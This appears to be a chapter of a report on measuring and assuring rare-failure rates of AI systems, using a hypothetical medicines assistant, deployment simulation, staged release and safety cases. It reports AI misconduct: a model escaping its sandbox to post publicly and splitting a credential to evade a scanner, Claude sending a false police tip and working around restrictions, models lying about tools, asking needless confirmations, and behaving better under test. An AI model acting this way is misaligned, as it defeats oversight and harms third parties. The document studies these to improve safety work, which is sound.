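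Butler and Finelli also warn that deciding whether each output is correct may take longer than producing it. At a minute per answer, pharmacists would need 50,000 hours, almost 30 years of one person's work, to mark 3 million answers. An automated check can catch most dose errors, but not a reply that failed to send the user to a pharmacist when it should have. The operator also needs 3 million realistic questions, perhaps from conversations with an earlier version, and has to repeat the work whenever the supplier changes the model. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* gives a requirement of about three billion clean runs for a target of one failure in a billion, which is 25 years of the assistant's normal use.

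### What earlier evidence can add

The confidence bound doesn't take into account what the operator knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is how likely each possible failure rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the results. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, then after ten runs without a failure, the probability that the next run fails is 1/12. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same calculation to development methods. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the next system still has about a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

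They also work out what to expect after a period *t*₀ without failures if the observer knew nothing beforehand. The probability of a further period *t* without failures is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without a failure. After 3.0 million clean answers, the medicines assistant would have a 3/13, or 23%, chance of answering the next month's 10 million questions without a dangerous answer. At least one dangerous answer would therefore still be likely that month, even though the test result is consistent with a limit of ten a month.

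A stronger prior gives a stronger conclusion, but someone has to justify the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the system has to run for a million hours before it has an even chance of failing, and the testers have only 1,000 hours for testing. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, they essentially have to believe that it does before they start.

How much should a clean result change someone's mind? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing two possible harm rates, a high one *p*ᵤ and a low one *p*ₛ. Kaur works at the research lab of a security company. After *n* clean tests, the odds in favour of the high rate are multiplied by

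((1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ))^*n*

If a system gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, the odds that its harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, which is good evidence for the lower rate. The same result multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 0.77, which is almost no evidence. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests against this standard and found them adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

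For the medicines assistant, the result depends as much on the prior as on the tests. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that the true rate is three in a million and an 80% chance that it is 0.5 in a million. After 1 million clean tests, rather than 3.0 million, the chance of the higher rate falls to 2%. If the higher rate is instead 1.1 in a million, the same tests only reduce its chance to 12%. The first prior needs fewer tests because it assumes that the assistant is either safe or clearly unsafe, with nothing in between.

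Past results are the most natural source of a prior. If the previous version passed 3 million tests, the operator might count them as 1 million tests of the new version and run only 2 million more. The operator would have to justify counting a third of the old tests. Since an update can change any answer, a sceptical reviewer could reasonably refuse to count any of them.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that engineers can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability and should treat their remaining doubt formally. That doubt can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose the medical director is 99% sure that the assistant meets its limit of one dangerous answer in a million, and is willing to rule out any rate above one in 1,000. If she cautiously assigns the remaining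 1% probability to a rate of one in 1,000, the probability that the next answer is dangerous is about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the 1% chance that the assistant misses its limit.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone questions

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each query, they measure the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no reply in the test fails, some queries are more likely than others to produce a failure. The researchers take the ten highest probabilities, fit a line to show how the highest probability grows with the number of queries, and extend the line to a larger number of queries.

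The method assumes that −log *Q*(*n*) is a power of *n*, where *Q*(*n*) is the failure probability that one query in *n* exceeds. The line is therefore straight only when log(−log *Q*(*n*)) is plotted against log *n*. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this continues, the worst query in 10,000 will fail once in 100 replies, and the worst in 100,000 will fail once in ten. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures.

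Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, were too low 72% of the time. In a separate experiment that used multiple-choice questions to test for power-seeking and similar choices, the forecast of the highest probability of such a choice was off by 0.05 on average.

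In most of the experiments, the researchers studied one specific output, because they could calculate its probability directly from the model's word probabilities. For a broader kind of failure, they had to collect at least 100 replies to each query. Using this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would cause a failure more than half the time.

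The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, and that the ten worst queries show how the rest of the tail behaves. The first assumption would fail if users changed their questions in response to the model's replies. For the medicines assistant, a tenfold error is the difference between ten dangerous answers a month and a hundred, so a forecast couldn't replace the 3.0 million tests. The operator could use it to find the questions that come closest to failing and to see whether problems are likely as use grows.

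### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tackles the randomness in replies. Testers hold the question fixed and draw replies from a different distribution, in which failures are common, then correct for having done so. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the real model gives reply *y*, and *q*(*y*) its probability under the sampling distribution. With *N* sampled replies, the estimated failure rate is

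(1/*N*) Σ [*p*(*yᵢ*)/*q*(*yᵢ*)] *F*(*yᵢ*)

where *F* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that is 100,000 times more likely under *q* than under the real model counts as only 1/100,000 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average provided that *q* gives some probability to every failure the real model can produce.

The estimate can still be badly wrong if the sampling distribution *q* makes some failures common and misses others. Suppose that, for one question, the assistant confuses two drugs in 0.4 replies per million and gets the dosing frequency wrong in 0.6 per million, so the true failure rate is one in a million. Sampling from *q* raises the first mistake to 20% of replies but leaves the second unchanged. In a sample of 1,000 replies, about 200 will confuse the drugs, each with a weight of two in a million, and the estimate will be about 0.4 in a million. The frequency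 mistake will almost certainly not appear. Repeated samples will give nearly the same estimate, so it will look reliable.

If the frequency mistake appeared once, it would have a weight of 1 and raise the estimate to about 1,000 in a million. The estimates average out to the right value over a vast number of repetitions, but almost every individual estimate is too low. If *q* gave the mistake zero probability, even the average would be wrong.

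Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested an importance-sampling method on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they had independent estimates of the true probability. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events on GPT-2, 128 samples were enough for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of about 16 on average. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. They warn that the weights in a sample can't show that the sample covers failures nobody has seen.

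*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) combines importance sampling with extrapolation from a setting where failures are common. In its main example, a coding model fails if it compares secret passwords in an insecure way. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. On versions of Qwen3-8B, about 1,000 labelled replies were enough to estimate failure rates down to about one in 100,000. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation when failures took a single form. When they took several forms, importance sampling was sometimes far off and extrapolation did better.

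Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use similar statistics to estimate how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. No one has yet checked such a method on a frontier model at the rates that matter for the medicines assistant, and doing so would take the millions of direct samples that the method is meant to avoid. The methods also need the probability of each reply under both distributions, which the assistant's operator may not be able to get from its supplier. Even a perfect estimate for one question would not cover the other questions people ask.

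### Guaranteed lower bounds

All these estimates can be too high or too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of each word in turn. Like the search that Lin and colleagues use for agents, their search concentrates on the continuations that look most likely to become harmful. They then add up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. This total is a lower bound because any harmful replies the search missed can only increase it.

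They tried this on three open models, with a budget of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each setting. Ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, so its lower bound was always zero, while its upper bounds ranged from about 4% to 28%. The search usually found a lower bound above zero. In the best case, its lower bound was 1.3 in a million, while the upper bound from sampling was about 10%. The true probability could be anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of about 75,000.

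A lower bound on the rate of harmful replies can refute a claim of safety but cannot establish one. If the claim is that a prompt produces harm at most once in a million replies, a lower bound of 1.3 in a million disproves it. A lower bound of one in a billion is compatible with a true rate of one in a billion or one in ten, because the search may have missed the most likely harmful replies. Nazeri and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the program that labels replies as harmful. In most of their experiments, the program checked for words on a forbidden list, so a harmless reply containing one of those words would also have counted as harmful.

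The medicines assistant's supplier could use such a search on common questions. Suppose one question makes up one in 1,000 of all questions asked, and the search proves that at least one in 100 replies to it states a dangerous dose. That question alone produces at least ten dangerous answers per million questions, or a hundred a month, so the operator's claim is false even if the assistant answers every other question safely.

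## Predicting behaviour before release and checking it in use

The operator of the hypothetical medicines assistant needs millions of test questions like the ones next month's users will ask, and the best source is what people asked the previous version. OpenAI has built a forecasting method called deployment simulation on this idea, and has compared the method's forecasts with what its models did after release.

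### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages to the old model, without any identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest, including the old model's reply.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
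3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Settle on a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a parent told the medicines assistant that her child had a fever, gave the child's age, and then asked how much paracetamol to give. The simulation would keep the conversation up to and including her question and have the new version answer it.

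Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before replying. They used conversations with each model to forecast the next one's behaviour, which gave three sets of forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

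The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

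Half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The summary puts the worst errors at roughly ten times larger, and the paper includes one forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

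| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

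The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that false statements of fact would halve, and they rose.

In OpenAI's headline result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's usual tests, made from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, were right in seven. But three of their six misses were ties on extremist content, where the tests recorded a failure rate of zero for both releases. Without those ties, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten cases and the tests in seven. When Williams and colleagues included misaligned actions, such as lying about tools, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

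A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the researchers' preregistered test gave no support for preferring the simulation (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the comparison had looked better for the simulation, partly because of an error in copying one of the old rates, which the researchers found and corrected.

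Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than reusing the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Splitting the categories this way favours the simulation, because the old rate is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in the first group. Developers also can't know before release which categories will fall into that group. They could still calculate both forecasts and investigate where the two differ. This would have correctly warned OpenAI about lying about tools, but it would also have suggested an improvement in the browser trick that didn't happen.

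To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages a second time. The users and the model were the same, so any large difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Differences caused by the simulation explained most of the biggest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live product, and say they have since fixed this. Forecasts for later releases would show whether the fix worked.

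All these comparisons use the same graders before and after release. A grader that missed half of all harassment would halve both the forecast and the measured rate, so the comparison would not reveal the error. The study is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can predict what its graders will flag, but the graders need separate checks.

### New and rare misbehaviour

The browser trick, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations from these releases. Their automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations found the trick, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

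The same search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated how common a new kind could be without being detected. If the search detects any kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 replies, and there are at most ten new kinds, they can be 95% confident of catching every kind that occurs more than about once in 35,000 replies. The weak point is the first assumption, because nobody can check whether the search would detect a kind of misbehaviour that no one has thought of.

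OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The medicines assistant's limit of one dangerous answer in a million is a fifth of that rate. Its operator could replay more conversations but would still need a grader accurate enough to mark them. Williams and colleagues also suggest choosing riskier conversations and correcting for that choice, as other rare-event methods do.

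Replaying real conversations greatly reduces evaluation awareness. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of examples in each group of traditional tests. Reasoning about oversight was also about as rare in simulated conversations as in real ones. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself, and a new model might notice that the earlier replies weren't its own.

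### Simulation by outsiders and for agents

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that volunteers shared in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned actions rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

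This method is accurate enough to detect that one company's model misbehaves ten times as often as another's, but not to check whether a model's rate of misbehaviour is within a set limit. It may also work less well for models from companies other than OpenAI, because the conversations came from ChatGPT.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other programs, which change all the time. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the harm the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second model invent the tools' responses. Its researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used a coding agent. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

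They then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so a different judge might notice flaws that this one missed. The original session also helps less when the new agent acts very differently from the old one, and those are the cases developers most need to know about.

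### When users change with the model

The simulation holds the users' messages fixed, but people adapt to a new model. They give harder tasks to a more capable model and may stop checking its answers. Their next message also depends on the model's last reply, and the simulation covers only one reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their experiments on this were preliminary.

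Suppose the medicines assistant's new version gives 0.4 dangerous answers per million questions about adults and four per million about children. Parents found the old version unhelpful, so only 5% of its questions were about children. Replaying those questions would give a forecast of 0.58 dangerous answers per million, within the limit of one. If parents hear that the new version is better and questions about children rise to 25% of the total, the rate becomes 1.3 per million and exceeds the limit, even though the separate rates for adults and children are the same as in the simulation.

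In OpenAI's study, changes in what people asked caused fairly small forecasting errors. But each release was a moderate improvement on the last, in a product people already knew, and the researchers warn against treating the results as evidence about bigger changes. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore give better forecasts.

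The study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, users who hadn't agreed to share their data, and companies that build the model into their own products. The medicines assistant's operator is such a company, so it would have to run its own simulation. It would need permission to use its customers' questions, and access to the new model before the supplier switches off the old one.

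### Staged release

Because forecasts can be wrong, developers often give a new model to a few people first and widen access if it behaves well. A staged release limits how many people a bad model can harm before somebody notices. This is what the medicines assistant's operator could expect to see in a month at each stage:

| Share of users | Questions | Dangerous answers at one in a million | Dangerous answers at one in 10,000 |
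|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 million | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone | 10 million | 10 | 1,000 |

A month with 1% of users would expose a model that often gives dangerous answers, as long as somebody recognised them, but the 100,000 answers from that month would be far too few to check the actual limit. The first users should also resemble the rest, because a trial with the operator's own staff would reveal little about how the model performs with frightened parents.

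*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI first allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company. During that use, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on the public website GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to confine it, then posted its entry on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised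 pieces and had its program reassemble them, so that the whole credential was never visible to the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity. One of the misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage only because it timed out, and a stricter reviewer might have rated its severity by what it would have done otherwise. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

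OpenAI presents this as a success for gradual release, and it partly was, since the company found the problems before giving more people access. But the contest entry became public while access was still limited. Although OpenAI quickly closed it, several contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. A model that can act on the outside world can affect people who don't use it, even when access is limited.

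Deployment simulation would probably have missed these problems too. The earlier models' sessions ended when those models stopped trying, so the model simulating the tools would have had no record of what happens when an agent continues.

### Indicators tied to claims

After the full release, the medicines assistant's operator needs to know if any claim in its assurance case stops being true. Each important claim or assumption needs its own indicator, with a trigger that the operator sets in advance. These are invented examples:

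| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely misstates a database entry | Dangerous doses that the checking program holds back | More than 50 in a day |
| The assistant finds the right entry | A weekly sample for which pharmacists look up the entry themselves | Any mismatch that could seriously harm someone |
| The assistant refers people to a pharmacist when it should | Review of conversations that mention pregnancy, breastfeeding or kidney disease | Any dangerous answer |
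| Database entries are up to date | Time between a manufacturer's change and the operator's update | More than 24 hours |
| The supplier gives notice before changing the model | Daily check of the version number | Any unexpected version |
| Users ask the kinds of questions the tests covered | Share of questions about children | More than 10% |

Doses that the program holds back make a good indicator because they are fairly common and hurt nobody. Suppose the model writes a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers and the program misses one in a hundred of them. The program then holds back about 33 a day, and ten a month reach users. An alarm set at 50 a day would go off falsely about once a year. If an update doubled the model's errors, the program would hold back about 66 a day, and the alarm would almost certainly go off on the first day. The operator could take months to notice the same change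 from the dangerous answers that reach users, which would rise from ten a month to 20.

A fall in the number can also be bad news, because a new model may word doses in a way the program misreads.

An alarm may also be silent because somebody has switched it off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use disabled some of Anthropic's safety filters for about 50,000 people working through outside vendors. The setting also disabled the logging, so the only trace of flagged messages was in the raw transcripts. The assistant's operator could guard against this by sending a test account a reply with a known wrong dose through the live system every day and checking that the alarm goes off.

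### Searching records of real use

The operator could also have pharmacists read a random sample of conversations each month. They would almost never find a dangerous answer, but they would learn what people ask about and which replies confuse them. To find dangerous answers, they would do better to read conversations where harm is likely, such as those in which the user mentions a second medicine or comes back to report feeling ill. Like deliberately hard test questions, these conversations can't be used to estimate the overall rate of dangerous answers.

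Automated searches can cover far more, but they can't find incidents in data that people leave out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered a batch that the search had left out. This batch contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

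Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search is much stronger evidence than the first, though it could still miss an incident if the scan didn't flag the transcript or if Claude misjudged it.

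### Incident reports

Users' reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 GitHub reports about coding tools. After filtering them with language models and checking the rest by hand, they confirmed 547 safety failures and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. More than 65% happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software, which are ordinary tasks that safety research has mostly overlooked. In one case, an agent chose an expensive database for a small project, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

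These numbers can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a report. People are more likely to report a deleted database than a subtle error, and they can't report errors they don't notice. Suppose the medicines assistant gives ten dangerous answers a month and users report one in 20. The operator then has a 60% chance of receiving no reports that month. At 100 dangerous answers a month, that chance falls below 1%. A month without reports is therefore good evidence that the assistant is not giving 100 dangerous answers a month, but almost no evidence that it meets its limit.

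Sometimes the person affected doesn't know that an AI was involved. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of one of its tools.

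On July 18, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted a Philadelphia police form saying it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

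Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not tell the police about the tip until October 7, more than 11 weeks later. The police found it in their records marked as spam, and nobody had passed it on to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic believes all the cases had minimal impact, and attributes most of them to Claude working around a restriction when it should have stopped. It has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring will catch such behaviour.

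Anthropic had a list of forbidden actions, much like a hazard log, and this action wasn't on it. Any developer's list can have such a gap, so it is very important to notice failures quickly. If an update raised the medicines assistant's rate of dangerous answers to one in 10,000, taking two months to notice would mean about 2,000 dangerous answers. Its assurance case should include a claim about how quickly the operator would notice such a change. The operator could support this claim by running drills in which somebody plants a fault without telling the people who watch the indicators.

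### A field record with numbers: Waymo

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has one of the best records of any AI system in public use. By September 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives Waymo's estimate that they were involved in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance. With an 82% reduction, that means about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports larger reductions for pedestrians and cyclists.

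These are the company's own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, has done a separate comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven relatively little there.

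IIHS had to adjust the crash data to make the comparison fair, because companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. Only 22% of the companies' 736 crashes on public roads qualified. Waymo was also the only company that published its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for the others. IIHS concluded that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

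The evidence is weaker for the worst crashes because there have been so few. Waymo's figures up to March 2026 show 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a 94% reduction, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 50. Three is a small number to base a rate on, though the difference from 50 is far too large to be chance. Deaths are even rarer. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires about 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo has only now driven about that many miles in total.

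A chatbot's operator would find it much harder to produce a record like this. A crash happens at a known time and place, usually leaves visible damage, and has to be reported by law. When someone takes a wrong dose at home, the harm may come hours later, and the doctor who treats them may never hear about the chatbot. Miles are also a fairly good measure of a car's exposure to risk. The number of questions a chatbot answers is a weaker measure, because one question about methotrexate may carry more risk than a thousand about throat sweets. IIHS could also compare Waymo with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places, but nobody has counted how often people get a dose wrong after asking a pharmacist, searching the web or guessing.

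The medicines assistant's operator could collect some of the missing data. It could ask a random sample of users a day later what they took, and compare this with what they should have taken. It could do the same with people who called a pharmacy's telephone line. A few thousand replies couldn't confirm a limit of one in a million, but they might show whether the assistant's users make more mistakes than the pharmacy's callers, including mistakes that come from misreading a correct answer.

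### When to reopen the case

When a trigger goes off, the operator has to decide how much of the assurance case to reconsider. If a database update is late, staff can correct the entry and find out what caused the delay, and the rest of the case still holds. A new model may change any answer, so the operator has to repeat the tests, run a new simulation on recent questions and start another staged release.

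Adding new tools requires more work than replacing the model. If the assistant becomes able to reorder prescriptions, the operator has to revisit the hazard analysis, because the existing hazards all involve somebody reading a reply. Old conversations would also be a poor guide to its behaviour, since nobody has yet asked it to order anything.

A change in users is the easiest change to overlook because it can happen without the company doing anything. A newspaper article might bring in thousands of people caring for elderly relatives who each take eight medicines. The unchanged assistant would still pass its old tests, but those tests would no longer represent its users. The operator should reopen the claims about test questions whenever the mix of users' questions moves outside the range it tested.

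A single dangerous answer doesn't breach a limit of ten a month, but if the assurance case doesn't include its cause, the operator has to add the cause and allocate part of the limit to it.

The operator should also keep a record of how its forecasts turned out. If the last three simulations each predicted a third of the real rate of dangerous answers, the medical director shouldn't accept a forecast of 0.5 in a million for the next version, even though that is half the limit.

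Some triggers call for action before anyone knows the cause. For example, the operator might return to the previous model as soon as held-back doses double, and investigate afterwards. That is only possible if the supplier still offers the previous model. Suppliers retire old models, so the operator should have a contract that keeps it available until the new one has finished its staged release.

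## Safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models

Developers of frontier models can't list every way their models might hurt someone, because customers use them for so many things. They have mostly chosen a few catastrophic harms, such as large cyberattacks and attacks with biological weapons, and made a separate safety argument for each.

### Three kinds of argument

A developer can argue that its model can't cause the harm, that safeguards prevent people from getting the model to cause it, or that the model wouldn't cause the harm even if it could.

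Inability is the simplest argument to make. If a model can't find weaknesses in software even with expert help, the argument doesn't depend on who uses it or how it tends to behave. The evidence is a set of tests that the model fails even though the testers did their best to help it, for example by giving it tools and training it on similar problems. The model may still have failed because the testers missed better instructions or tools that users could find after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single round of such tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

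If the model is capable, the developer can base the safety case on safeguards. These include training the model to refuse, checking who its users are, and running classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and replies. The best evidence comes from people who try hard to get past these safeguards, but real attackers can keep trying. If a classifier randomly misses one dangerous request in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, unless the developer closes the account first. Real misses are less random, so a wording that works once will often work again, and its inventor can share it. Safeguards also do nothing while they are switched off, as some of Anthropic's were for outside vendors, or if a thief copies the model.

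An argument from trust is the most ambitious kind. The developer claims that the model could do harm but reliably won't, and supports this with tests of its behaviour, records of real use and studies of its internal workings. But a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test, or do things that it describes as harmful when asked about them, as Claude Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's simulations.

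A developer that can't trust a capable model can still argue that restrictions and monitoring would prevent serious damage even if the model tried to cause it.

### The 2024 template for cyberattacks

At a time when developers relied largely on inability, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, showed how to write such an argument out in full. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at UK AISI. Their template uses the Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation, and one branch of it runs roughly like this:

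- The system poses no unacceptable risk.
  - It poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it.
    - It poses no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks.
      - It can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
        - It scores below the threshold on tests of finding weaknesses and on tests of exploiting them.
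          - Evidence: the test results and an independent review of them.

The top-level claim covers every kind of harm, so a complete case would need similar branches for biological weapons, loss of control and other dangers. The claim sets no numerical limit on risk because Goemans and colleagues thought nobody could reliably check one.

The safety case divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. These categories cover every possible attack only because "novel" means anything that isn't conventional. Nobody can write a test for an attack that hasn't been imagined, so for novel attacks the developer has to show that it will watch for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency.

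For conventional attacks, the developer describes the possible attackers, methods and targets. It has to test the model on at least the easiest combinations, on the reasoning that a model that can't help a beginner with a basic attack is unlikely to be a serious concern with the others. This reasoning is less reliable for language models than for people, because models sometimes fail easy tasks and succeed at hard ones.

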